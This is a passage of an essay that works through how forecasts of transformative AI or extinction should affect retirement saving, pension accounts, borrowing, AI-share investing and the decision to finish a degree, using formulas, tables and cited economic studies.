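The 30-year-old's q is 55%, so the formula suggests saving about a fifth to a quarter of salary, where someone with no AI forecast would save a third. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, their spending in retirement will be 55% of what it was while working if g is 1, or 74% if g is 2. Anyone unsure of their g can start from these results and ask which level of retirement spending they would accept in exchange for spending more now.

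The calculation gives a saving rate of a third of salary, which is more than most people save, mainly because it leaves out state pensions. Leaving out interest matters less than it seems. If g is 1, the return doesn't affect the saving rate, because a higher return makes each saved dollar more rewarding but also reduces the number of dollars needed, and the two effects cancel. If g is above 1, higher returns lower the saving rate.

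A state pension lowers the best savings rate considerably. *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) answered Soares by citing the average American retiree's Social Security cheque, $2,095 a month, as a small sum. It is small, but it comes to about 30% of an $84,000 salary. If a pension of that size is paid in every future where savings would be useful, retirement spending becomes 2s + 0.3. The best rate for someone with no forecast then falls from 33% to 23%, and the 30-year-old's falls to between 10% and 16%. At a q of 20%, the best rate is zero if g is 1 and 6% if g is 2.

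If Soares's odds held until 2061, q for a 30-year-old would be below 9%. Without a state pension, the same formula would still give a savings rate of about 4% of salary if g is 1 and 13% if g is 2. With the pension, the rate would be zero. So someone who holds similar odds and expects Social Security to survive if humanity does could stop saving without making an arithmetic mistake, though the odds could be wrong or might not hold until 2061.

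### Saving in proportion to the odds

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft posted on the EA Forum, David Denkenberger proposed a simple rule, which is to multiply what you would otherwise save by the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. For the 30-year-old, that chance is 10%, so the rule gives about 3% of salary.

This is very low because it assumes savings do no good in any future with transformative AI. Denkenberger mentions exceptions, since governments might not provide a basic income or might provide less than a person wants. Replacing his probability with q accounts for those cases and gives the last column of the table, 18% for the 30-year-old and 7% for someone with a q of 20%. Both figures are still lower than the formula's.

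Early cuts in saving do little harm and later ones do a lot, because each further cut takes a dollar from a poorer retiree and gives it to a richer worker. A proportional rule treats every cut as equally harmful. If the 30-year-old follows it and saves 18% of salary, they spend 82% while working and would live on 37% in retirement. If g is 1, a dollar is then worth 2.2 times as much to the retiree as to the worker. Even after multiplying by the 55% chance of using it, saving one more dollar is worth about 1.2 times as much as spending it. The rule is right for a person whose g is around 0.75 to 0.8, who minds a poor old age somewhat less than the people in either column of the table.

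Denkenberger conceded that his first calculations supported saving somewhat more than his rule suggested. He kept the rule because people are more likely to use something simple, and because most of his readers were young enough to adjust later. He made exceptions for people whose employers match their contributions generously and people who think AI will soon automate their job, who may do better to save more. For the latter group, though, he suspected that learning to change direction quickly would be more useful than money.

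Denkenberger would give away much of the money that the rule frees up, while donations can still make a difference. Some people suggest spending it on experiences they may not get another chance to have, but he pointed out that most of those things will become cheaper and easier if AI turns out well. His argument is stronger for people who expect a good outcome, since those who expect a bad one have no reason to wait for lower prices.

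One reader of the draft had a different reason for saving little. If a person is no more than a chain of psychological connections, the reader argued, then whoever retires in forty years is in effect a different person, and saving for them is closer to charity than to prudence. This argument has nothing to do with AI, but the formula can account for it. Someone who cares half as much about their distant self as their present one can halve q, which lowers the 30-year-old's figure from 22% to 12% if g is 1. Most people would find it hard to feel so detached from their future self if that self had no money.

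### Why short timelines can mean saving more

The prospect of transformative AI or catastrophe may make savings less valuable, but if AI takes over most paid work, people will also have less time to earn money to save.

The 0.5 in the formula is the number of retired years divided by the number of working years (20/40). If wages stop after 20 years and the person lives for another 40, the ratio becomes 2. The table shows the resulting saving rates. The lower figure in each range is for g = 1 and the higher is for g = 2.

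| q | Wages stop after 20 years, no state support | Wages stop after 20 years, support worth 30% of the old salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 47% |
| 0.55 | 52–60% | 24–36% |
| 0.2 | 29–47% | 0–16% |

If g is 1 and there is no state support, a person who expects this future should save at least 33%, the rate for someone with no forecast, unless q is below 25%. Believing in short timelines is therefore consistent with saving. Someone who expects wages to end in mid-career and sees an even chance that savings will be useful should save heavily.

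The table assumes that the person knows when wages will stop, but the 30-year-old does not. Their 55% combines a 10% chance of the ordinary world with a 45% chance of changed worlds in which money still works. If the outcome is settled after 20 years, and wages end in all of those changed worlds but continue in the ordinary one, the best saving rate until then is 49% with g at 1 and 58% with g at 2. These rates are not far below those for certain job loss.

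These rates are too high for most people, and some of the assumptions behind them are pessimistic. Denkenberger expects savings to grow quickly during the transformation and the cost of living to fall. If each saved dollar bought four times as much when it was needed, the 60% in the table would drop to 43%, but the 52% at g = 1 would stay the same. State support has a larger effect, as the second column shows, but nobody knows whether states would provide it. For a time, new medical treatments might also go first to those who can pay, which could make savings worth more than they are now.

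*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers think technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most anxious generation* (Fore, 2026) reported that 51% of Gen Z fear AI will cut their retirement savings. These fears are a reason to save more, and most of the people who hold them presumably do not expect extinction, so they have little reason to save less.

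### The race for a share of AI

Savings may also determine who benefits when AI replaces workers. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an economic model of this idea. All households in the model start with the same wealth and hold the same beliefs about when transformative AI will come. These beliefs come from Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, and the forecasting site Metaculus. When the AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI does all the work that people did. The wages they earned go to whoever controls the AI workers, and a household's share of those workers depends on its wealth on the day of arrival.

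The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI workers depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 every household gets an equal share, which amounts to keeping its old wages. At λ = 1 shares are proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI workers. At higher values, richer households get a more than proportional share.

Musk's and Krym's views correspond fairly closely to the first two settings, which assume the same arrival date and differ only in who gets the proceeds. At λ = 0 the proceeds are split equally. Households expect to be far richer later whatever they do, so they spend now, as Musk advises, and run down what they own for the first 5 to 12 years. At λ = 1 households with the same forecast start by saving around 80% of everything the economy produces, to avoid what Krym called the permanent underclass.

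In the model, every household saves more, so none ends up richer than the others. Each consumes less but gets the same share of AI workers as it would have if nobody had saved extra. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all held back.

The pressure to own capital raises interest rates. In the model, only capital counts towards a household's share of AI workers, so households demand more interest to lend their money instead of buying capital. At λ = 1, the initial rate on a one-year loan is 9.85% with Cotra's forecast and 16.34% with the Metaculus one, against about 3% for both at λ = 0. Thirty-year rates rise from 7.2% and 5.7%, respectively, to a little over 12%. Raising λ to 4, which makes the split of AI workers more unequal, increases the one-year rates only to 10.87% and 18.51%.

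Maresca says that saving rates of 80% are extreme and that real households would respond less. One reason is that few households share forecasters' beliefs, while in the model they all do. Saving more gains no household in the model a larger share, but only because every household does it. If most people expect the world to carry on as before, a single believer who saves more now would end up with a larger share.

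It might still be a small one. At λ = 1, a household with a tenth of the average wealth gets a tenth of the average household's income from AI workers, and at λ = 2 it gets a hundredth at most. Most 30-year-olds have far less than the average wealth, which the very rich raise, so a few more years of careful saving would not secure their old standard of living. Maresca also assumed the link between wealth and control of AI without deriving it from markets or politics. A government that taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone an income would move the economy towards λ = 0.

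The model leaves out catastrophe, although it builds on earlier work by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that included it, so it is a poor guide for anyone who shares Soares's forecast. In the model, each saved dollar earns a payoff when AI arrives, but people who die at that point would not collect it. For the 30-year-old, who gives catastrophe a 25% chance once AI comes, this removes about a quarter of the incentive to save for that payoff. Soares's odds would remove most of it.

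### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Formulas describe how much people should save given their beliefs. Economists have also studied two settings where beliefs about survival vary, to see whether people actually save this way.

Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, asked about 4,500 Americans aged 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78 how likely they were to live another one, two, five or ten years, and compared the answers with official mortality tables. Young people underestimated their chances of survival and old people overestimated theirs. The young seemed to give too much weight to rare, vivid causes of death, such as plane crashes. An earlier version of the study found that telling half the respondents the true odds made little difference to their answers.

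Pessimists also saved less. In that earlier version, Heimer and colleagues compared people far below the average in optimism about survival with people equally far above it (two standard deviations in each direction). The pessimists had a 33% chance of saving around 10% of income and a 40% chance of spending everything, compared with 50% and 24% for the optimists. The share planning to leave their savings alone for at least ten years was 22% among pessimists and 44% among optimists. Optimism about survival was linked to saving at least as strongly as financial literacy was, and the link held up when the economists allowed for income, education and tolerance of risk.

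They were cautious about calling this cause and effect, since it would be unethical to make people believe they would die sooner. When they put the survey beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving, the young saved 26% less than they would with accurate beliefs. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 10%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is built, though its direction did not change.

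The beliefs in that survey were about the respondent's own death, and someone who expects to die at 50 may still save for their children. Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, because a person who expects everyone to die has no heirs to save for. That fear was widespread at the end of 1983, when 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher.

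Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan, argued that fear of nuclear war had reduced saving. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) found that Americans after the Second World War saved less in periods when the threat seemed greater. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared private saving rates in twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984 with the percentage of people in each who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. In the United States 54.5% were that worried and the saving rate was 9.6%, compared with 38% and 19.3% in Japan.

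After allowing for income growth, age structure, pensions and work among older men, he estimated that the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for every 10 additional people per 100 who expected war. The result held when he left out the United States. When he weighted all countries equally instead of giving larger ones more weight, the effect was about half as big and could easily have been due to chance. The version published in 1990, which used nineteen countries, kept the 4.1-point estimate.

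An effect that large is hard to believe. By 1989 the share of Americans who expected a world war had fallen from 52% to 29%, which by Slemrod's estimate should have raised the saving rate by more than nine points. But American households saved a smaller share of their income at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning. Other things changed that decade too, though a nine-point rise would have been difficult to offset.

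Evidence about individuals is more convincing because it compares people living under the same government and tax rules. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, and had less ambitious saving plans relative to what they already saved, even after allowing for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett et al., 1994) returned to the national figures with a new series of polls and again found that expecting war lowered saving during much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

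Together, the studies make it likely that expecting to die soon, whether individually or in a catastrophe that kills everyone, reduces saving somewhat. They don't show that people calculated how much less to save. Someone gloomy about war may also be gloomy about money and most other things, and controlling for psychological differences in a telephone survey can only partly account for that.

### What ten years without contributions costs

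Suppose the 30-year-old would otherwise pay $10,000 a year into a pension until 65, but instead pays nothing until 40. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, all 35 years of payments would grow to about $903,000, and the last 25 years of payments would grow to about $477,000. Skipping the first ten years, or 29% of the payments, reduces the final sum by 47% because the earliest payments have the longest time to grow. Skipping the ten years from 50 to 60 instead would reduce it by about 18%.

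| Yearly return after inflation | Share of the final sum lost | Extra payment needed from 40 to 65 to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 40% |
| 3% | 40% | 66% |
| 5% | 47% | 89% |
| 7% | 54% | 119% |

Living standards fall by less than savings do. If the 30-year-old spreads the money evenly over 20 years and also gets the average Social Security cheque, they have about $49,000 a year to live on, against $70,300 without the gap, or 30% less throughout retirement. That is a serious loss, but it leaves them far from destitute and with a good deal more than the cheque alone, which is all they would have if they never started saving again.

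In exchange, they had $100,000 to spend or give away in their thirties. Each of those dollars, if saved, would have grown to about $4.26 by age 65. If money mattered equally at every age, skipping the contributions would be worthwhile whenever q was below about 23%. At the 30-year-old's q of 55%, it isn't worthwhile, because each dollar spent gives up an expected $2.34 in retirement. An employer's match lowers the break-even q. If $3,000 of the yearly $10,000 comes from the employer, a worker who stops contributing has only $7,000 more to spend, which brings the break-even q down to about 16%.

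Skipping a single year of saving at 30 costs about 6% of the final sum, so a person who stops can start again after a year or two with modest damage. But they may see little reason to start again. Ten uneventful years would raise the 30-year-old's q only from 55% to about 60%, since q depends mostly on what follows AI's arrival. Someone who stopped because of a low q will still have nearly the same reason at 40, when a year's contribution has ten fewer years to grow.

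## Where to keep savings, and whether to borrow

Some people who still save avoid pension accounts because they expect to be dead, or to have no use for the money, by retirement age. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) thinks this is often a mistake, at least in the United States, because the chance of wanting the money in old age is large enough to plan for, and savers can withdraw it earlier than many of them realise.

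### Opening a locked account early

An American 401(k) has two advantages over an ordinary investment account. First, the saver avoids the separate tax on gains that applies to an ordinary account. Workers with a traditional 401(k) pay income tax on withdrawals but not on contributions, while those with a Roth 401(k) pay it on contributions but not on withdrawals in retirement. Second, many employers add a matching contribution to what the worker pays in.

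In exchange, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, charges an extra 10% on most withdrawals before the age of 59½, on top of any income tax. It waives this penalty for people who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55, and in cases such as permanent disability, terminal illness and very large medical bills. People who leave earlier can avoid it by taking "substantially equal periodic payments", which are yearly withdrawals based on life expectancy that must continue for at least five years and until at least age 59½. People who still work for the employer have fewer options. Many plans let them borrow up to half of their balance but withdraw money only in hardship, which doesn't in itself cancel the penalty.

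Roth savings are easier to withdraw early. The owner of a Roth IRA, an account held outside the workplace, can take out their contributions, but not the growth, at any time without tax or penalty. Kaufman points out that a worker can get the same access to Roth 401(k) contributions by moving the account into a Roth IRA, though often only after leaving the employer.

Suppose the 30-year-old earns $84,000, puts $7,000 into a traditional 401(k) this year, and gets $3,000 from the employer. The saver could instead take the $7,000 as pay, lose 22% to income tax and invest the remaining $5,460 in an ordinary account. Both accounts grow by 5% a year, with no inflation. On withdrawal, the saver pays 22% income tax on the 401(k), plus the penalty before age 59½, or 15% tax on the gains in the ordinary account. The table shows what is left, ignoring state taxes.

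| Money taken out | 401(k) with match | 401(k) without match | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year, penalty paid | $7,100 | $5,000 | $5,700 |
| After 10 years, penalty paid | $11,100 | $7,800 | $8,400 |
| At 65, no penalty | $43,000 | $30,100 | $26,400 |

Someone who empties the matched account at 40 and pays the penalty still has about a third more than the ordinary account would have given them. Their income tax rate at withdrawal would have to reach about 39%, above the top federal rate of 37%, for the ordinary account to be better. Without a match, emptying the account at 40 leaves them with about 7% less than the ordinary account would, and a match of eight cents on the dollar would cover that. The main drawback is that an employer can make workers wait up to six years before the whole match is theirs. The middle column applies to anyone likely to leave sooner.

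People with short timelines are most likely to need the money early if AI takes their job, and in that case the penalty costs less than the table suggests. The account would hold about $16,300 after ten years. Someone with no other income would owe almost no income tax on that, so they would keep about $14,700 after the 10% penalty. Kaufman adds that eligibility for means-tested benefits in the US generally depends on savings in ordinary accounts but not in retirement accounts, and that retirement accounts are better protected in bankruptcy.

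The case for saving in a pension is weaker in Britain, where savers generally can't touch a private pension before 55, rising to 57 in 2028, and the tax on an unauthorised withdrawal can reach 55%. Employers' contributions are still a strong reason to pay in the first few per cent of salary, but someone who expects to stop earning at 45 has a good reason to keep some savings outside the pension.

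### Shares in AI companies as insurance

The choice of investment matters too, because some investments would do well in the same future in which their owner lost a salary. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this for shares in AI companies. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the preface, and AI agents wrote the rest. Chen acknowledges in the preface that errors remain, including a proposition about households blocking AI development that is wrong as written. The results on share prices don't depend on that proposition, and the formula for ordinary shares reproduces the published figures.

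The household in the model fears a sudden jump in AI's abilities that makes the economy richer and the household poorer. In the main example, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so the household has a quarter less to spend. It strongly dislikes such losses (its g in the saving formula is 4), so an extra dollar would then be worth about three times as much to it as a dollar today.

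AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the jump and 32% after it. Because the economy also grows, their dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, while those of other companies rise to 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so investors bid up their price. If the jump has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares for 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.5%, AI shares sell for 15.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares for 11.1 times.

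The protection is only partial because the household can't buy everything that gains from the jump. Founders and early investors hold much of the valuable stock privately, and some of the companies that will profit most may not exist yet. Public listings, such as the one Anthropic was preparing in September, let households buy more of this stock, but not all of it.

Cost also limits the protection. Suppose the 30-year-old spends $60,000 a year and would lose a quarter of that ($15,000). On Chen's figures for a 1% yearly chance, they would need about $180,000 of AI shares for the rise in dividends to cover the loss. Demand for this insurance has doubled its cost. If AI shares were priced like ordinary shares, $90,000 would be enough, but few 30-year-olds have even that much.

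The model is a poor guide to how many shares to buy. Its published results stop at a 1% yearly chance, whereas the 30-year-old puts the chance of arrival at 6.4% a year. At that rate, even if a quarter of arrivals end in catastrophe, the formula gives no finite price for any share, because the jump can happen repeatedly in the model, halving the household's share each time. Chen also notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ has risen roughly 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the theory, but that part of the difference comes from higher earnings.

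Still, the basic idea of holding AI shares as insurance is sound for someone whose wages AI threatens. If AI disappoints and the shares crash, they lose money but probably still have a salary. An employee of an AI company, however, could lose their job in the same crash. Most savers already have some of this insurance, because funds that track the S&P 500 hold a lot of AI stock.

### Nobody collects on extinction

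Insurance of this kind is worthless against extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money or accept it as payment. Shares, gold and land would be worthless too. In Chen's model, if a fifth of the jumps end in extinction, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 times dividends to 20.5.

A person can bet that investors will come to fear AI or expect fast growth from it. In a January 2023 forum post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested betting against long-term government bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, and someone who has sold borrowed bonds can buy them back for less. They noted that Christiano had written publicly that he held, or had held, a bet against 30-year bonds. But the bet pays only if investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, and a sudden catastrophe would leave no time for prices to adjust.

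The remaining option is to get the money before the predicted extinction. A believer can spend savings, give them away or borrow. A sceptic can also pay the believer now in return for a larger sum later, as the economist Bryan Caplan did with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for the extinction forecast.

### When borrowing makes sense

Chow and colleagues give the extreme example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, they expect to repay $5 on average. Borrowing attracts them at any interest rate below 100%, because at 100% they would owe $20 and expect to repay $10.

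The effect shrinks quickly with less extreme odds. For the 30-year-old, the chance of catastrophe in the coming year is about 1.6% (a quarter of 6.4%), which justifies paying only about 1.6 percentage points more interest. At Soares's odds of 6.7% a year, the figure is about 7 points. Neither comes close to justifying credit card debt, which commonly has an interest rate above 20%.

Most lenders also want repayments from the first month, so a borrower avoids only the instalments due after the catastrophe. A ten-year loan of $50,000 at 10% costs about $8,100 a year, or $81,400 in all. On Soares's odds, the borrower would expect to repay about $56,700 before the catastrophe, which is still more than they borrowed. On the 30-year-old's odds, they would expect to repay about $75,000.

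The bigger danger is that AI transforms the economy and everyone survives. The 30-year-old puts the chance of that within ten years at 36%, against 12% for catastrophe. By that estimate, they are three times as likely to live through the transformation, possibly in debt and without a salary, as to be spared the debt by catastrophe. If these events come later than forecast, the borrower repays everything with interest and has less to save with in middle age. A fixed-rate loan at least protects them from rising rates. At the start of December, Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that investors had fully priced in another quarter-point rise on 9 December.

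### What interest rates suggest about the forecast

Whether borrowing is cheap for a believer depends on whether lenders already share the forecast. Chow and colleagues argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that interest rates would be higher if they did. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save and some reason to borrow. When many people expect either, fewer lend, and interest rates have to rise to attract enough lenders.

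Economists write this as

real interest rate = impatience + g × growth rate

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, impatience includes the chance of dying, and g is the same measure as in the saving formula. With impatience at 1% and g at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common assumption for transformative AI, gives 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but everyone saw a 10% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be about 13%.

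Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a fuller version of the model used a forecast. The chance of arrival started at 2% a year and rose to 4%, and 15% of arrivals ended in extinction. The real rate on a 30-year loan came out at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A median arrival date ten years away added 6.5 points to the 30-year rate, and one five years away added 13. Real rates in the paper's data had never passed 5%, so the paper concluded that investors gave very little probability to transformative AI within ten years. Raising the share of arrivals that end in extinction from none to all raised the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so a high rate wouldn't show whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

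Their evidence linking real interest rates to growth is stronger than their evidence linking rates to the risk of death. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, although this pattern was not formally tested and the data cover only a few decades. There is almost nothing to measure for extinction, so they relied on how people respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

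Rates have risen a lot since then. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) put the 30-year real rate at around 3% in August, near an 18-year high. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gave a similar figure for ten-year loans in early December. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate. If AI explained the whole rise of about 1.4 points since 2022, investors would be putting that chance at a little over 20%, compared with the 30-year-old's 67%.

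AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise, at least not through expected growth. The analysts Robertson quoted mostly blamed borrowing by governments and technology companies. Firms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reported an analysis that attributed much of the year's rise to expectations about short-term rates. Some strategists see a growth effect, though. Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026) reported that one at JPMorgan Private Bank thought investors might expect an AI productivity boom. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reported that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields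 to AI, mostly through growth expectations. A fifth of 1.4 points is about 0.3, less than the rise the model gives for a 10% chance by 2043.

### Why good AI news can lower rates

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bonds around the time of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current price, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner, whereas Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that yields should have risen.

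In the simplest model, the falls in yields mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited plenty less likely. It would be odd to draw either conclusion from a surprisingly good AI model. The implied effects are also suspiciously large. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calculated that an earlier version of the estimates would mean that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. Björkegren then added models that anyone can download and run. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the releases of these open models and fell by about as much around the others, so the effect of all 47 releases together was close to zero.

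Other economists accept that yields fell but explain this without pessimism about growth. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes the American government a safer borrower, because tax revenue rises with the economy and spending hardly does. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt and, if investors fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. In Maresca's earlier model, a race for AI wealth pushed interest rates up, but in a newer one they fall. According to the newer model's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans drops to near zero. If AI enriches shareholders and leaves other people worried about their wages, those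 people have a reason to save more, which would push rates down.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" can take different forms. People who expect more of what they already own may see little point in saving, but people who expect new medicines that add decades of healthy life might want as much money as possible when those go on sale.

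These objections weaken the inference from low interest rates to long timelines but don't remove it, because low rates are still hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in imminent extinction, or in rapid growth that enriches nearly everyone. They fit better with a belief that AI will soon make a minority very rich.

### Could investors simply be wrong?

Investors may also be slow to react, though Chow and colleagues doubted this and gave examples of prices that moved before the public knew why. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in companies producing other radioactive metals barely moved. Lithium was later revealed to be the bombs' secret ingredient. Chow and colleagues estimated that if interest rates were three percentage points too low, investors were passing up about $1 trillion in gains on American government bonds alone.

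The lithium comparison is too favourable to investors, since those who guessed right about the bomb didn't have to wait decades for the answer. Someone betting on AI may have to hold a losing position for years, and a lender can close it before the forecast comes true. Market expertise doesn't guarantee foresight about AI either, as the professional forecasters' poor scores in Todd's comparison suggest. But Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that bond investors do pay attention to AI news, though it is unclear how they interpret it. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reported on 15 October that ten-year yields had fallen 0.09 percentage points in a day, although two high inflation reports would normally have pushed them up.

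Market prices reflect one more informed, dissenting opinion, which deserves some weight when the 30-year-old averages their odds. They give little guidance on which bonds to hold. A fund of 30-year bonds loses roughly 20% of its value for each point that rates rise, so it is a bad place for savings if Chow and colleagues are right about growth and a good one if Lustig or Maresca is right. Shorter bonds avoid most of that risk. Anyone who followed the January 2023 advice to bet against long inflation-linked bonds would have gained roughly a quarter of the bonds' initial price by August 2026, before counting the interest they owed on the borrowed bonds. If Robertson's analysts are right, most of that gain came from heavy borrowing by governments and technology companies, whatever the investor believed about AI.

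## Whether to finish a degree

A degree, like a pension, requires a sacrifice now for a return spread over decades. But students mostly give up time, and they can't recover part of it early, as a saver can by accepting a 10% penalty. Someone who leaves with two years to go may get little for the years already completed, so leaving university is a more drastic step than cutting a pension contribution.

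### Who has left, and for what

Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* relays an interview Alice Blair gave to Forbes in August 2025. Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she worried she "might not be alive to graduate". She feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and thought most of the ways it might arrive would end in extinction. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to go back.

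Blair's class would normally graduate in 2027. A student with two years left would have to put the risk of extinction at about 29% a year to face a 50% chance of dying before graduating. On Soares's odds, the chance is about 13%, and on the 30-year-old's, about 3%. A 13% chance is alarming, but extinction would also cut short whatever the student did instead. The fear is a reason to leave only if the student has a better way to spend the time. Blair left for a job at an organisation trying to prevent the disaster.

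Nikola Jurković, who belonged to Harvard's AI safety club before graduating, estimated that about ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years, and he expected many more to follow. He also estimated that more than 100 students there were considering work on AI safety. Even if all ten came from that group, roughly nine in ten of its members stayed enrolled. These are one person's estimates for a city with an unusual concentration of such students, and nobody seems to have made a wider count.

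Many more students leave to join AI startups, according to Landymore. Their reasons have little in common with Blair's. Someone who gives up a degree for startup shares is betting that AI will be valuable and that money will be worth having when the shares pay off.

Others share the fear but still finish their degrees. One Canadian computer science graduate worried that the time might have been better spent working on AI safety, but that choice would have been harder to explain to family who did not believe in the danger. The student took electives for pleasure, including introductory Japanese, thinking there might not be much time left.

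### Does each year in college shorten a short career?

Jurković told Forbes that if AI automates a student's career by the end of the decade, every year in college is "one year subtracted from your short career". He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. College does take up years the student could have spent working, but a degree may also raise what they earn in the years that remain, so the question is whether the higher pay makes up for the lost time.

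Suppose a student would earn W a year by leaving now, or W + P after graduating, where P is the degree premium. The student has n years of study left and earns nothing while studying. Transformative AI arrives with a constant annual hazard h, and after that the degree makes no difference to income, whether because everyone is dead, out of work or receiving the same payment.

With a constant hazard, the average wait for AI is 1/h years, so the student who leaves expects to earn W/h before it comes. The student who stays has a chance of e^(−hn) of graduating before AI arrives. (This is the continuous version of the earlier formula for getting through n years.) If that happens, the average wait from graduation is again 1/h years, so the student expects to earn

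e^(−hn) × (W + P)/h

This is more than W/h, and finishing pays, if

e^(−hn) > W/(W + P)

In other words, the chance of graduating in time has to be greater than the leaver's pay as a fraction of the graduate's.

If W is $40,000 and P is $20,000, that fraction is two thirds. With two years left, the break-even hazard is a continuous rate of about 20% a year, or an 18% chance of arrival in any one year, which puts the median arrival date 3.4 years away. With four years left, the break-even hazard is about 10% a year, and the median is 6.8 years away. A student with the 30-year-old's odds has a median of about ten and a half years and should finish in both cases. A student with Soares's odds has a median of just under ten years and should also finish in both cases, if extinction is the only reason for leaving.

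Jurković's own forecast gives a closer result, which depends on how certain the date is. If full automation comes in exactly five and a half years, a student with two years left earns $220,000 by then by leaving now and $210,000 by finishing. If five and a half years is instead the median, and automation has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does, the expected totals are about $317,000 for leaving and $370,000 for finishing. Finishing earns more in this case because automation may well take ten or fifteen years, and the graduate would collect the premium throughout. With four years left, leaving earns more in both cases, though by only about $30,000 if the date is uncertain. His argument is therefore much stronger for a first-year student than for one halfway through.

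Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years because problems such as hallucinations and reasoning errors remained unsolved. AI has since improved faster than nearly all forecasters expected, which weakens his argument, although his five years run until 2030. If he is right, spending two more years on a degree hardly matters, because a career of ordinary length easily makes up for them.

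### Tuition, visas and what a student learns

The basic calculation leaves out tuition, the wages students earn while studying, and the greater value of money now than money later. The same formula can include all three if tuition is added to forgone pay, part-time wages are subtracted from it, and the student's discount rate is added to the hazard. The table gives the break-even median for each case. A student whose own median is later than the figure shown gains financially by finishing.

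| Assumption changed | Two years left | Four years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Student earns $10,000 a year while studying | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| Tuition is $10,000 a year | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |
| Future money is discounted by 3% a year | 4.0 years | 9.7 years |
| Tuition and discounting together | 5.0 years | 12.8 years |
| Degree premium is $10,000 | 6.2 years | 12.4 years |
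| Leaver earns $20,000, graduate still earns $60,000 | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |

A student with the 30-year-old's odds and two years left should finish in every row of the table. With four years left, the same student should leave if they pay tuition and discount future money, or if the premium is half as large.

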